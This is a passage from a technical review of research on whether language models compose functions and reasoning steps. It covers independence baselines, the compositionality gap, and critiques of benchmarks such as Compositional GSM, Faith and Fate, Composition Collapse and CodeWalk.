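The researchers chose nine functions with six programs each and fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They made three training sets of equal size, adding four of the six programs for none, five or all nine functions. Accuracy on the remaining programs rose substantially as more functions appeared in training, but improved very little when none did. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't remove the effect, so the model wasn't just recognising names.

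This shows that a program can be new as text without testing generalisation much. The result is weaker evidence about composition, because two solutions to a problem share more than the function they compute. They also take the same kinds of input and give similar ranges of answers, and a model could learn those patterns without following the steps. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control the structure of these programs and that other mechanisms may contribute.

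### Three ways to make a program new

All these tests tell the model which functions to apply. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, instead gave models examples of a program's inputs and outputs. The model had to infer the program and apply it to another input. Their Compositionality Benchmark has three splits:

- **Larger shifts:** models train on moving a sequence 1 to 5 places to the left, and the test uses 6 to 10 places.
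- **Extracting a sub-function:** models train on shifts of 7, 8 and 9 places, and the test uses shifts of 1, 2 and 3.
- **Composing functions seen only alone:** models train on more than 20 single operations, such as reversing a sequence or adding 2 to each item, and the test chains two or more of them.

The main system in the paper, the Neural Language Interpreter, represents a program as a series of tokens from a vocabulary that it learns during training. It executes them one at a time. At test time, it can also search for a better program by repeatedly adjusting the tokens to fit the examples. Every method below scored 100% on the kinds of program it had trained on, but their accuracy on the new ones varied enormously:

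| Method | Larger shifts | Sub-function | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with the examples in its prompt | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Latent Program Network, with search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, without search | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, with search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

The Latent Program Network also searches, but it represents a whole program as a single vector. The comparison suggests that search helps most when the program consists of separate, reusable parts. Macfarlane and colleagues saw this reuse on larger shifts. Their system had learned one token for a shift of one place and another for a shift of two, and it built a shift of eight from four of the first and two of the second. The search took a lot of computation, though. On the composition split, it ran 100 steps from each of 8,192 starting points.

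The sub-function split has a loophole. Each sequence has 20 items, and items that leave the front rejoin at the back, so three shifts of 7 have the same effect as a shift of 1. Shifts of 2 and 3 can be made the same way (7 + 7 + 8 and 7 + 8 + 8). A system could score 100% by chaining shifts it had already learned, without extracting smaller shifts from them. That would still be composition, but not the kind this split is meant to test.

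The composition split could have a similar problem if some chains of two operations match a single operation from training. For example, a shift of 1 followed by a shift of 2 is a shift of 3. Such overlaps might account for some of the baselines' 13% to 29%.

### What if nobody knows the training data?

All these splits assume that the experimenter controls what the model has seen. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, argue that this no longer holds for large language models. The held-out combinations may have already appeared in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and no later split can undo that. They call this problem "combination leakage".

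Pruthi and colleagues assumed that Llama3-8B had not trained on predicting program outputs, and reported its accuracy before fine-tuning as evidence. A low score would make it unlikely that the model had practiced the task extensively, but it wouldn't show that the programs themselves were new to the model.

Xu and colleagues propose doing without a split. They give the model every example in a small dataset and ask it to write a program that reproduces them all. In their task, a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of symbols. Each letter has two possible values and controls four cells, so there are sixteen strings in all. The researchers convert the model's program into a table of rules and measure its size by counting the letters and cells in every rule:

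```
a separate rule for each letter value:   8 rules × (1 letter + 4 cells)     =  40
a separate rule for each whole string:  16 rules × (4 letters + 16 cells)   = 320
```

A correct program of size 40 scores 100, and one of size 320 scores 0. Each grid the program gets wrong adds 20 to its size, so a program can't score well just by being short.

The scores depended heavily on how the grid was arranged. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 96 when each letter controlled a row and the letters and rows were in the same order. It scored 27 when each letter controlled a column, and less than 1 when each controlled four random cells. The sixteen examples contain enough information to find the rules in every case, so these models were relying on patterns that are easy to spot in text. These results don't show how current models, which are much stronger, would do.

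This score probably can't replace a test on new combinations. Xu and colleagues also showed models eight of the sixteen examples and asked for the missing grids. When the letters controlled rows, Alibaba's Qwen-Max got every answer right, but its programs scored 47. When the letters controlled 2 × 2 blocks, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 87% of the answers right, but its programs scored 2. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two measures. To write a compact program, a model must discover the rules and describe them in full, but it may well be able to apply a pattern it can't describe.

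Xu and colleagues generate their grids at random, so a model is unlikely to have seen those particular combinations in pretraining, and an ordinary held-out test on them is still informative. Leakage is a much more serious problem for benchmarks like LiveCodeBench, whose programs come from public websites.

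## How can failure to compose be told apart from failure on the parts?

A model may answer a two-step question wrongly because it got one of the steps wrong or because it failed to combine them. To distinguish these causes, researchers also ask about each step separately. They can then compare the model's score on the two-step questions with the score they would expect from its performance on the individual steps.

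The independence baseline is the expected score if the parts succeed or fail independently. Among the questions whose parts the model answers correctly, the compositionality gap is the share that it still gets wrong when the parts are combined.

```
independence baseline = p1 × p2 × ... × pn     (p1 is the accuracy on part 1, and so on)

                        questions with every part right and the composed answer wrong
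compositionality gap  = -------------------------------------------------------------
                        questions with every part right
```

Suppose a model answers 100 two-step questions and gets 90% right on each part. The baseline for the composed score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. A score of 81% would not indicate a failure to compose, even though it is lower than the score on either part. A score of 65% would need an explanation beyond errors on the parts. If all 65 correct answers are on the 81 questions where the model gets both parts right, the compositionality gap is 16/81, or about 20%.

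### When the baseline misleads

Errors on the parts are often not independent, because a question about an obscure film tends to be hard at both steps. If a model gets 90% on each of two parts, the share of questions with both parts right can range from 80%, if no question has errors on both parts, to 90%, if the errors all fall on the same questions. A score of 65% is below that whole range. For ten parts at 90% each, though, the baseline is 35% and the true share could be anything from 0% to 90%, so the baseline is a poor guide to long chains. The compositionality gap avoids this problem because it directly counts the questions with every part right.

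The baseline is also valid only if the answer requires every part. A model that guesses or has memorised the composed answer can be right even if it fails a part. These correct answers raise the composed score and can hide failures to combine the parts.

The list of parts may also be incomplete. Suppose the two-step question also needs a third step that nobody tested, such as converting units, and the model gets it right 80% of the time. The expected score is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 64.8%, which explains the 65% without any failure to compose.

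### Press's gap, then and now

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the gap between answering a question's parts and answering the whole question in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the models consistently failed some questions whose parts they could answer. The gap did not shrink in the larger GPT-3 models. Khandelwal and Pavlick still found a gap of 39% in the largest Llama 3 model when it had to answer directly.

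Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *AgentCoMa* on Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions by Press and colleagues. They let models write out their reasoning. Averaged over 16 models, the models answered each step correctly 69% of the time, both steps 53% of the time and the composed question 52% of the time. The independence baseline for getting both steps right is 0.69 × 0.69 = 48%, which is below the observed 53%, so errors on the two steps tended to coincide.

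Their own benchmark, AgentCoMa, combines a common-sense choice with one arithmetic operation. One question gives the dimensions of a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom and asks how many square metres of floor need mopping. The model has to recognise that only the kitchen needs mopping, then multiply its dimensions. On AgentCoMa, the same models got both steps right separately 80% of the time but answered the composed question correctly only 51% of the time.

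Alazraki and colleagues define the gap as the difference between those two scores, which can make it look much smaller than it is under the definition above. They also report how many of the wrong composed answers came from questions with both steps right, so the other version can be estimated:

```
Bamboogle:   48% wrong × 19% with both steps right =  9%      9 / 53 = 17%
AgentCoMa:   49% wrong × 74% with both steps right = 36%     36 / 80 = 45%
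```

| Benchmark | Both steps right | Composed question right | Difference | Estimated share failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 53% | 52% | 1 point | 17% |
| AgentCoMa | 80% | 51% | 29 points | 45% |

On Bamboogle, the models got both steps right but the full question wrong on about 9% of all questions. They also got the full question right despite failing a step on about 8%, so their accuracy on full questions was close to the share where they got both steps right. Some of these mismatches are probably noise, since each model answered each question only once.

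On AgentCoMa, errors on the individual steps are too few to explain the models' lower scores on composed questions. Llama 3.3 (70B) scored 94% and 96% on the two steps. Multiplying these gives a baseline of 90%, and the model did get both steps right 90% of the time, but it scored only 73% on the composed questions. People without special training scored 83% on the composed questions and got both steps right 79% of the time, so the questions aren't inherently confusing. Longer prompts don't explain most of the gap either, since adding the irrelevant numbers to the common-sense questions lowered accuracy much less than composition did. The 16 models tested have between 3 and 141 billion parameters and don't include the strongest current systems.

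### Chaining two school problems

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) introduced Compositional GSM, which uses word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of primary-school mathematics. The answer to one problem becomes a number in the next. This example has the same structure:

```
Problem 1:  A box holds 12 pens. How many pens are in 3 boxes?             36
Problem 2:  Mia has 40 stickers and gives away half. How many are left?    20

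Chained:    Let X be the answer to problem 1. Mia has X stickers
            and gives away half. How many are left?                        18
```

To get the new answer, the researchers change the number in a short program that solves the second problem and rerun it. They choose problems and numbers so that the new answer is a positive whole number fairly close to the old one. This keeps the arithmetic at about the same difficulty, so a model that can solve each problem should be able to solve the pair.

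*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* compares the score on the pairs with the product of the scores on the separate problems. Most models scored below that product, and the gap was larger for small, cheap and mathematics-specialised models. The paper attributes the gap to distraction by the extra text and to poor reasoning on the second problem.

In a similar study of 14 models, *From A and B to A+B* (Xiao and Zhao, 2025) found that joining two problems with a logical connection could significantly reduce accuracy. It used one handmade dataset and two synthetic ones. A drop alone is weak evidence of a failure to compose, because a model that scores 95% on each problem should score only about 90% on the pair. The automated pipeline that helped with the annotation was 98.2% accurate, so faulty problems might account for another point or two. A much larger drop would need one of the explanations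 below.

### Four explanations for a shortfall

| Explanation | Why the composed answer is wrong | What should fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | Each step is another chance to make a mistake | More reliable steps, or checking the work |
| Unstable parts | The model got a part right once but can't do so every time | Counting only parts that it gets right repeatedly |
| Too little reasoning | The model works less on each part than it would on that part alone | More reasoning |
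| Failure to combine | The model can do the parts but doesn't connect them correctly | Practice at combining, since better parts won't help |

The independence baseline already accounts for compounding error. In the example with two parts at 90%, compounding error explains the fall from 90% to 81%, but not the further fall to 65%. These two falls are easy to confuse in tasks with many steps, where researchers often don't measure the accuracy of each step separately.

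### Long multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied long multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. They represented each solution as a computation graph, in which every value is a node with arrows coming from the values needed to compute it. For 7 × 49, the steps are:

```
7 × 9 = 63            write 3, carry 6
7 × 4 = 28
28 + 6 = 34
join 34 and 3         343

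longest path:   9 -> 63 -> 6 -> 34 -> 343     (4 steps)
```

The graph's reasoning depth is the length of its longest path. Larger multiplications have deeper graphs and more values to keep track of at once.

Without special training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. Continuing the training long after the scores had levelled off did not help, and cost $50,000 for the version without written steps.

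Dziri and colleagues suggest that transformers mostly match pieces of a new problem to pieces they have seen in training. Some parts of a product don't require the whole calculation anyway. The last digit of 7 × 49 depends only on the 7 and the 9. They measure such shortcuts with relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about an output Y that an input X removes:

```
relative information gain = (H(Y) - H(Y given X)) / H(Y)
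```

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The gain is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if X gives no information about Y. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, so the gain is 1, and the models learned this pattern.

They also found that the partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data much more often than those behind wrong answers. That fits pattern matching, but it is only a correlation. Small multiplications have fewer steps and more common pieces, so they could be both easier and more familiar without the familiarity causing the success. On four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size not in the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in their written steps. The model evidently got those answers in some way that didn't depend on every step it wrote.

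Dziri and colleagues' analysis of errors is harder to interpret. A local error is a wrong result computed from correct values, and a propagation error is a correct step applied to a wrong value. Propagation errors were usually more common, which Dziri and colleagues take as a sign that models can do single steps but can't plan and combine them. But one early mistake makes every later value that depends on it wrong. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 64 and then does everything else correctly, it makes one local error and up to three propagation errors. Each of those propagation errors still applies the right function to an intermediate result, which is what composition requires.

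### Do errors have to compound?

Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that failures are unavoidable on long problems. Suppose each step turns a correct state into a wrong one with probability ε, and a wrong state into a correct one with probability c. If s(n) is the chance of being correct after n steps, then:

```
s(n) = (1 - ε) × s(n-1)  +  c × (1 - s(n-1))

in the long run:   s = c / (c + ε)
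```

With ε = 1% and c = 0, the chance of being correct after 100 steps is 0.99^100, about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero. This conclusion depends on c being much smaller than ε. Dziri and colleagues argue that it is, because a model that has made a mistake can only return to the right value by luck. A model that rereads its work and corrects mistakes has a much larger c. If it repairs a wrong state 10% of the time, the chance of being correct levels off at 0.10/0.11, about 91%, however long the problem is.

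The argument would also apply to a person working with a pencil, so it isn't specific to transformers. It also doesn't show that ε has to stay at 1%. At 0.01%, a model that can't correct itself would still complete 100 steps correctly 99% of the time.

Later models have surpassed the limits of GPT-3 and GPT-4. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu, Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that models with long chains of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1, do extremely well on Olympiad-level mathematics. That would be almost impossible if errors compounded without correction. *OMEGA* still argues that these models often rely on a narrow set of strategies, and its benchmark tests new combinations separately from other kinds of generalisation. The pattern-matching claim in *Faith and Fate* remains open, since a model can be reliable over many steps and still do badly on an unfamiliar combination.

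### Checking the parts more than once

A model may answer "When was the telephone invented?" correctly but get it wrong when the question is reworded. The ordinary measure of the compositionality gap still counts that fact as known. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a wrong composed answer as a failure to compose only if the model answers every wording of every fact correctly and also answers each sub-question correctly on its own.

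The 390 questions are about the dates of historical events. In one, the model must order the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War by date. The extra check removed between 15% and 44% of the cases that passed the sub-question check alone, but it lowered the overall failure rates by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unstable facts explained only a small part of the failures. After both checks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, still failed 12% of questions with two events, 70% with four and 81% with eight.

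Three models with almost the same stability on individual facts, between 88% and 90%, failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the two-event questions. This suggests that knowing the facts and combining them are separate abilities, although the samples are tiny (the 47% is nine wrong answers out of 19).

Yu and colleagues use "depth" to mean the number of facts a question involves, not the length of a chain of functions. A model can look up eight dates in any order, since no date depends on another, and then has to sort them. Neither check tests whether the model can sort eight dates it already has, so some of the failures may come from that untested part.

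The instructions also asked for only one to four short sentences of reasoning, which is not much for eight events. When the researchers let Qwen3-8B reason at length, with up to about 16,000 tokens, it corrected 23 of 32 earlier failures. Without extended reasoning, its failure rate had climbed from 57% to 92% as the number of events increased. With extended reasoning, the rate no longer rose and was 29% for four events, 19% for six and 23% for eight. On these questions, too little reasoning explains far more of the shortfall than unstable facts do.

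Some of the remaining failures come from grading. A review of 251 failures across the models found that 70 were scoring or format problems in answers whose reasoning was largely correct. The other 181 included confused time boundaries and lost intermediate values.

In another test, the researchers put all the necessary facts in the prompt and used made-up people and places, so the model didn't have to recall anything. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered every sub-question correctly in 36 of 165 cases. The paper reports that the model failed the composed question in 88.9% of those 36 cases, but the paper's breakdown by task adds up to 28 failures, or 78%. Either rate is too high to be explained by poor recall.

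Reinforcement learning on questions that combine two or four events also helped, cutting the same model's failure rate on four-event questions from 70% to 25% while its knowledge of the individual facts barely changed. On eight-event questions, the rate fell only from 81% to 74%. If unstable facts had caused the original failures, the training should not have helped so much without making the facts more stable. Part of the gain may come from better formatting, which the training also rewarded, but the formatting and scoring problems in the review were too few to explain the full drop on four-event questions.

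### Less reasoning for each task

A model may also reason less about a problem when the prompt contains others. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) gave models several unrelated tasks at once. They chose only tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts when given each task alone, and measured its single-task accuracy in separate runs so that lucky successes during selection wouldn't distort the comparison.

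Accuracy fell by more than the error rates on single tasks would predict, except on two datasets of questions that need little reasoning. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when a prompt contained ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Nearly all responses stayed within the models' length limits, so running out of space didn't cause the drop.

On models with public weights, the researchers could also measure how much reasoning went into each task. It shrank roughly as a power of the number of tasks, k:

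```
reasoning per task with k tasks / reasoning on the task alone  ≈  k^m      (median m = -0.54)

k = 3:    3^-0.54  ≈ 0.55
k = 10:  10^-0.54  ≈ 0.29
```

With ten tasks in a prompt, a typical model therefore wrote less than a third as much reasoning for each one. Reasoning shrank by about the same proportion on long and short tasks, but accuracy fell most on the tasks that normally needed the most reasoning. Li and colleagues call this shortening implicit budgeting, because nobody had told the models to limit their reasoning. For Claude Opus 5 they report only total output, which fell from 689 tokens per task to 564 when six tasks shared a prompt.

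When the researchers deliberately cut the reasoning short, performance fell on the same kinds of tasks, which supports their explanation. They also grouped tasks by how badly each one did alongside others, and put the worst affected in small groups or alone. This used 43% fewer tokens on average without reducing accuracy. This result is weaker support, because separating those tasks would help whatever caused their failures.

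The paper calls a prompt with several tasks a "composition", but the tasks don't feed into one another, so a mistake on task 3 doesn't change the input to task 4. In Compositional GSM, by contrast, a mistake on the first problem gives the second problem the wrong number. The paper's result still matters for chained problems because it shows that accuracy can fall below the baseline even when no functions are composed. An experimenter could test for this by putting the two problems of a chained question in one prompt without linking them. If a model gets both right 65% of the time in that format and also scores 65% on the chained version, the link isn't causing the shortfall.

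### Failures that remain when the model has the parts

The most direct test for a failure to combine is to give the model the solutions to the parts. *Ineq-Comp* (Zhao et al., 2025) did this with systems that write computer-checkable proofs of inequalities. The benchmark makes elementary inequalities harder in ways that people find easy. For example, anyone who can prove a² + b² ≥ 2ab can prove a² + b² + c² + d² ≥ 2ab + 2cd by using the first result twice and adding. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did relatively well, but its performance dropped by 20% when it had 32 attempts at each problem. The 671-billion-parameter version also did worse on the composed problems than on the originals. All the systems still did poorly when the prompt included formal proofs of the parts, so the main cause can't be that they prove the parts unreliably or not at all.

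*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems and on each problem's "milestones", the intermediate answers on the way to its solution. Between 33% and 48% of the problems counted as composition failures, depending on the model. A review by another language model attributed 22% to 29% of these failures to grading or formatting errors, such as a correct answer that the grading program couldn't read. Excluding those errors lowered the range to between 24% and 37%.

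Some of the remaining failures came from lists of milestones that left out a necessary step. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B all the milestone answers for 18 problems, and it solved 16 of them at least once. One of the other two looks like a real failure to combine the milestones. Qwen3-8B solved each milestone separately in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem in all eight attempts even with both answers in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts from the same information, so the list of steps was evidently good enough. However, the researchers had switched off Qwen3-8B's extended reasoning, and it might have been able to combine the two answers with more room to work.

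## How well do models compose functions in programs?

Strong language models can usually work out what a short program prints, and they can often handle a chain of two or three short functions. Their accuracy falls as the chains get longer. In some tests it falls much further than their errors on the separate functions would predict, and in others it falls less than predicted. Programs are well suited to testing composition because running them gives the correct answer and every intermediate result.

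### Predicting what a program prints

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM with about 2.5 million parameters to read short Python programs one character at a time and write their output. The programs combine arithmetic, variables, if-statements and simple loops. One program starts with 8584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1500 and 7567, and prints 25011. A "nesting" setting controls how many times the program generator combines operations. Accuracy fell with deeper nesting and with longer numbers.

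Zaremba and Sutskever measured accuracy one character at a time, and gave the network the correct earlier digits before each prediction. This makes the scores higher than they would be under current methods. A network that gets each digit right 90% of the time would get only 59% of five-digit answers completely right (0.9^5) if its errors were independent. The test programs also came from the same generator as the training programs, so they were new but had familiar kinds of nesting.

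CRUXEval, a benchmark from 2024, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The model gets a function and an input and has to predict the output. The grader puts the prediction into the line `assert f(input) == prediction` and runs it (*From Brewing to Resolution*, 2026), so an extra space in a list doesn't make the answer wrong, as it would in the Saxton dataset. The output-prediction part of LiveCodeBench, which Pruthi and colleagues used, is similar.

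These short tests no longer separate the best models very well. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, made a harder one from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly LiveCodeBench's hardest. They asked models to predict each program's exact output on two inputs, one that produces a short run and one that produces a long run. They also asked for the values of several variables at two points in the long run, inside a loop and just after it. The models could reason in writing but could not run any code.

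| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

With reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 46.2% on short runs and 32.9% on long ones.

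A loop is a kind of function composition, because each pass applies the same function to the values that the previous pass left behind. But a model can sometimes get the result of a long loop without following every pass. One program in the test reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates a running total after each character. Its long input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times. The totals follow a simple pattern:

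```
after 1 pair         1 × 2   =        2
after 2 pairs        2 × 3   =        6
after 3 pairs        3 × 4   =       12
after 501 pairs    501 × 502 =  251,502
```

A model can reach the answer, 251,502, by working through a few pairs and extending the pattern, so a correct answer on inputs this regular doesn't show that the model tracked 1,002 intermediate results.

The lower scores on long runs also have several possible causes. Chen and colleagues point out that a longer input can make the program take different branches and produce larger numbers. Questions about variables require several correct values at once, so they would be harder than single-output questions even if the model followed the program equally well.

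### Chaining short functions

Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, chained different functions instead of repeating one. They took problems from existing benchmarks and fed the output of one function into another that accepts that type of input. This is one of their pairs from CRUXEval, with the code shortened:

```python
def f1(text):
    return 'space' if text.strip() == '' else 'no'

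def f2(text):
    shift = {'a': 'b', 'b': 'c', 'c': 'd', 'd': 'e'}
    counts = {}
    for ch in text:
        new = shift.get(ch, ch)
        counts[new] = counts.get(new, 0) + 1
    return list(counts.values())
```

The first function checks whether a text is blank. The second replaces a few letters with the next one in the alphabet, then counts how often each letter occurs. For an input of three spaces, the calls go like this:

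```
f1('   ')      returns 'space'
f2('space')    counts s: 1, p: 1, b: 1, d: 1, e: 1
               returns [1, 1, 1, 1, 1]
```

On its own, f2 can receive any text. For example, f2('abba') is [2, 2]. In this chain it receives only "space" or "no", so the answer is always five ones or two ones. Composing the two functions therefore makes f2 easier, because a model that didn't replace the letters would still get the right answer.

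The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models from early 2025, on one, two and three functions. The numbers in brackets are the independence baseline, based on the scores for single functions:

| Task | Model | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output (CRUXEval) | DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 79% (89%) | 79% (83%) |
| | QwQ-32B | 83% | 75% (68%) | 72% (56%) |
| Fill in missing code (SAFIM) | DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 17% (48%) | 16% (34%) |
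| | QwQ-32B | 49% | 13% (24%) | 9% (12%) |
| Translate Python to C (CodeLingua) | DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 86% (68%) | 85% (56%) |
| | QwQ-32B | 66% | 60% (43%) | 46% (28%) |

On output prediction, DeepSeek-R1 fell below the baseline and QwQ-32B stayed above it. Some of the high scores may come from chains like the one above, where the first function leaves little for the second to compute. The functions with matching types may also be easier than average. The baseline assumes that functions are as hard in a chain as they are alone, which may not be true here.

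Output prediction is also the only one of these tasks that clearly requires intermediate results. A model can translate two functions separately, without working out what the first returns. It can also fill in missing code without intermediate results, because the prompt describes each program. The drop from 69% to 17%, the largest in the table, is therefore weak evidence about function composition. Fang and colleagues did find cases where the models failed to carry values between functions. In other cases, the models repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. The composed version also required both pieces of code in a particular format.

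The researchers then had the models retry some of their wrong answers, choosing those whose written reasoning looked unusual. On CRUXEval, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 16 of 20 for single functions, but only 11 of 51 for pairs and 10 of 66 for chains of three. This suggests its errors on chains were less often careless slips. QwQ-32B's success rate did not fall steadily with length. It corrected 42 of 65 for single functions, 4 of 30 for pairs and 28 of 104 for chains of three.

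Both companies have newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-27B in the October 2026 test above. That test uses longer programs, so its scores don't show how much the companies' models have improved on chains of short functions.

### CodeWalk's graph of problems

The same team extended this method in October 2026. Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWalk*, start with a collection of existing problems, each with a known solution and an automatic way to check answers. They treat the problems as points in a graph and draw a line between any two that can be combined. To make a task from N problems, a program picks a random starting point and follows lines until it has N of them. It keeps the task only if it passes two checks:

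- **Nothing is already solved.** Every problem must still need solving after the program combines them.
- **The whole task is solvable.** The combined reference solution must pass the same check that later grades the models.

No language model takes part, so generating tasks is cheap and the difficulty isn't limited by what a model can invent. The researchers made over 1,700 tasks in four areas:

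| Area | What the model has to do | How the problems connect |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-bug repair | Fix several bugs in a real software project | The fixes change the same file |
| Proof completion | Add the annotations needed to prove Rust functions correct | Each function's output feeds the next |
| Complexity analysis | Say how a Python program's running time grows with its input | Each function's output feeds the next |
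| Clone equivalence | Decide whether two Java programs give the same results | Each function's output feeds the next |

The check that a problem starts out unsolved is strictest in multi-bug repair, where the tests for every bug must fail. In proof completion, the check only requires that the whole chain fail verification, so one of the functions might need no work.

These are the scores for the two strongest models in the study, in per cent, with the independence baseline in brackets:

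| Area | Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-bug repair | GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0 | 86.5 (100) | 78.6 (100) | – |
| | Kimi-K3 | 82.0 | 61.5 (67) | 43.5 (55) | – |
| Proof completion | GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0 | 69.0 (88) | 35.0 (83) | 0.0 (54) |
| | Kimi-K3 | 87.9 | 69.6 (77) | 57.9 (68) | 0.0 (28) |
| Complexity analysis | GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.8 | 65.0 (47) | 57.5 (33) | 35.0 (2) |
| | Kimi-K3 | 63.8 | 60.0 (41) | 48.8 (26) | 38.8 (1) |
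| Clone equivalence | GPT-5.6-Sol | 98.8 | 90.2 (98) | 89.3 (96) | 72.3 (89) |
| | Kimi-K3 | 95.3 | 87.8 (91) | 90.5 (87) | 73.3 (62) |

The paper concludes that composition makes the tasks harder for strong models, beyond the difficulty of the parts. The table supports this for multi-bug repair and proof completion, but it doesn't show that composition always adds difficulty.

### Several bugs at once

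Multi-bug repair isn't function composition in this report's sense, because all the bugs are present at once and fixing one doesn't produce a value that the next fix needs. For example, one task uses tabulate, a Python library for printing tables. One bug puts column headers in the wrong place, and another adds false headers to an empty table. The two bugs could be fixed in either order, although both fixes change the same function.

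GPT-5.6-Sol fixed all 200 bugs when each appeared alone, but only 78.6% of the groups of three. Luck on the single bugs can't explain the gap. Given 200 successes in 200 attempts, its true failure rate on single bugs is probably below 1.5%. Even at 1.5%, it would fix about 96% of the groups of three if failures were independent.

Fang and colleagues call a failure an interference error if the model fixed every bug in the group separately but failed to fix them together. These errors made up 8% of failures for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, 39% for Kimi-K3 and 100% for GPT-5.6-Sol. The 100% follows from the definition, because GPT-5.6-Sol fixed every bug separately and so could fail only when fixing them together.

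The definition of "interference" includes overlooking the third bug or running out of time, although the word suggests only that one fix breaks another. The limits were the same for tasks with one bug or three: 100 turns, $1.50 and 25 minutes. So the result shows that handling several bugs together is harder, but it doesn't show why.

### Proofs about chains of functions

Proof completion does involve chains. It uses Verus, a verifier that tries to prove that Rust code meets its specification for every permitted input. Each function has a contract, made up of preconditions that its input must meet and postconditions that its result will meet. When one function calls another, the verifier relies on the called function's contract and ignores its code.

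One of the tasks chains a function that takes the last character of each string with a function that looks for a "z":

```
["az", "by"]   ->   ["z", "y"]   ->   true
```

The model gets the code without its postconditions and has to write them, along with facts that stay true on every pass through each loop. If the first postcondition specifies only that the result has two items, the verifier can't prove anything about where the "z" came from. The contract has to provide the facts that the rest of the proof needs, much as an intermediate result provides a value.

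GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 94% on one function to 35% on three, whereas independent errors would predict 83%. This is the best evidence in CodeWalk that composing functions adds difficulty beyond that of the individual functions. The researchers kept only chains on which the original annotations passed verification, so every chain was solvable. But joining proofs is hard even with those annotations. Before this filtering, they passed on 86% of candidate tasks with one function, 57% with two and 30% with three.

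The size of the drop may depend partly on the software around the model. All the models used AutoVerus, a system that sends the verifier's errors back to the model for up to ten rounds of repair. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that, on a different benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini proved 20% of tasks with AutoVerus and 41% with another system. AutoVerus works on single functions, where GPT-5.6-Sol scored 94%, but it may handle longer programs less well. The drop also differs between models, since Kimi-K3 did worse than GPT-5.6-Sol on single functions but much better on chains of three.

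The scores of zero at ten functions are harder to interpret. Each repair could be at most 4,096 tokens long, which may not be enough to rewrite ten functions with their proofs. In 19 of the 100 tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol produced a program that Verus accepted, but the grader rejected all 19 because they left out required parts of the specification and so proved something simpler than the task.

### When one answer can hide a mistake

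On complexity analysis, Kimi-K3 scored 60.0% with two functions, well above the 40.7% expected under independence. With ten functions, it scored 38.8%, compared with a baseline of about 1%. The model can get the final answer right without judging every function correctly, so these scores don't mean that it became better at judging functions when they were in a chain.

Suppose the first function keeps the ten largest items from a list of n, and the second compares every pair of items it receives:

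```
                          alone         in the chain
keep the ten largest      linear        linear
compare every pair        quadratic     constant (always ten items)

whole program                           linear
```

A model might wrongly predict that the second function takes cubic time. It would fail on that function alone but still get the chain right, because processing ten items takes constant time whatever the function's complexity. The independence baseline therefore doesn't apply to this task.

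The researchers did block an easier shortcut, which is to find the slowest function in a chain and ignore the rest. They rejected any chain whose answer was the same as that function's label. Only 3.6% of the candidate chains with ten functions remained. The remaining chains are an unusual sample, which may partly explain why accuracy falls from three functions to ten.

A limit on reasoning can look like a failure to compose. Qwen3.5-9B scored 53.8% on single functions and 3.8% on pairs, but nearly all of its failures on pairs were timeouts.

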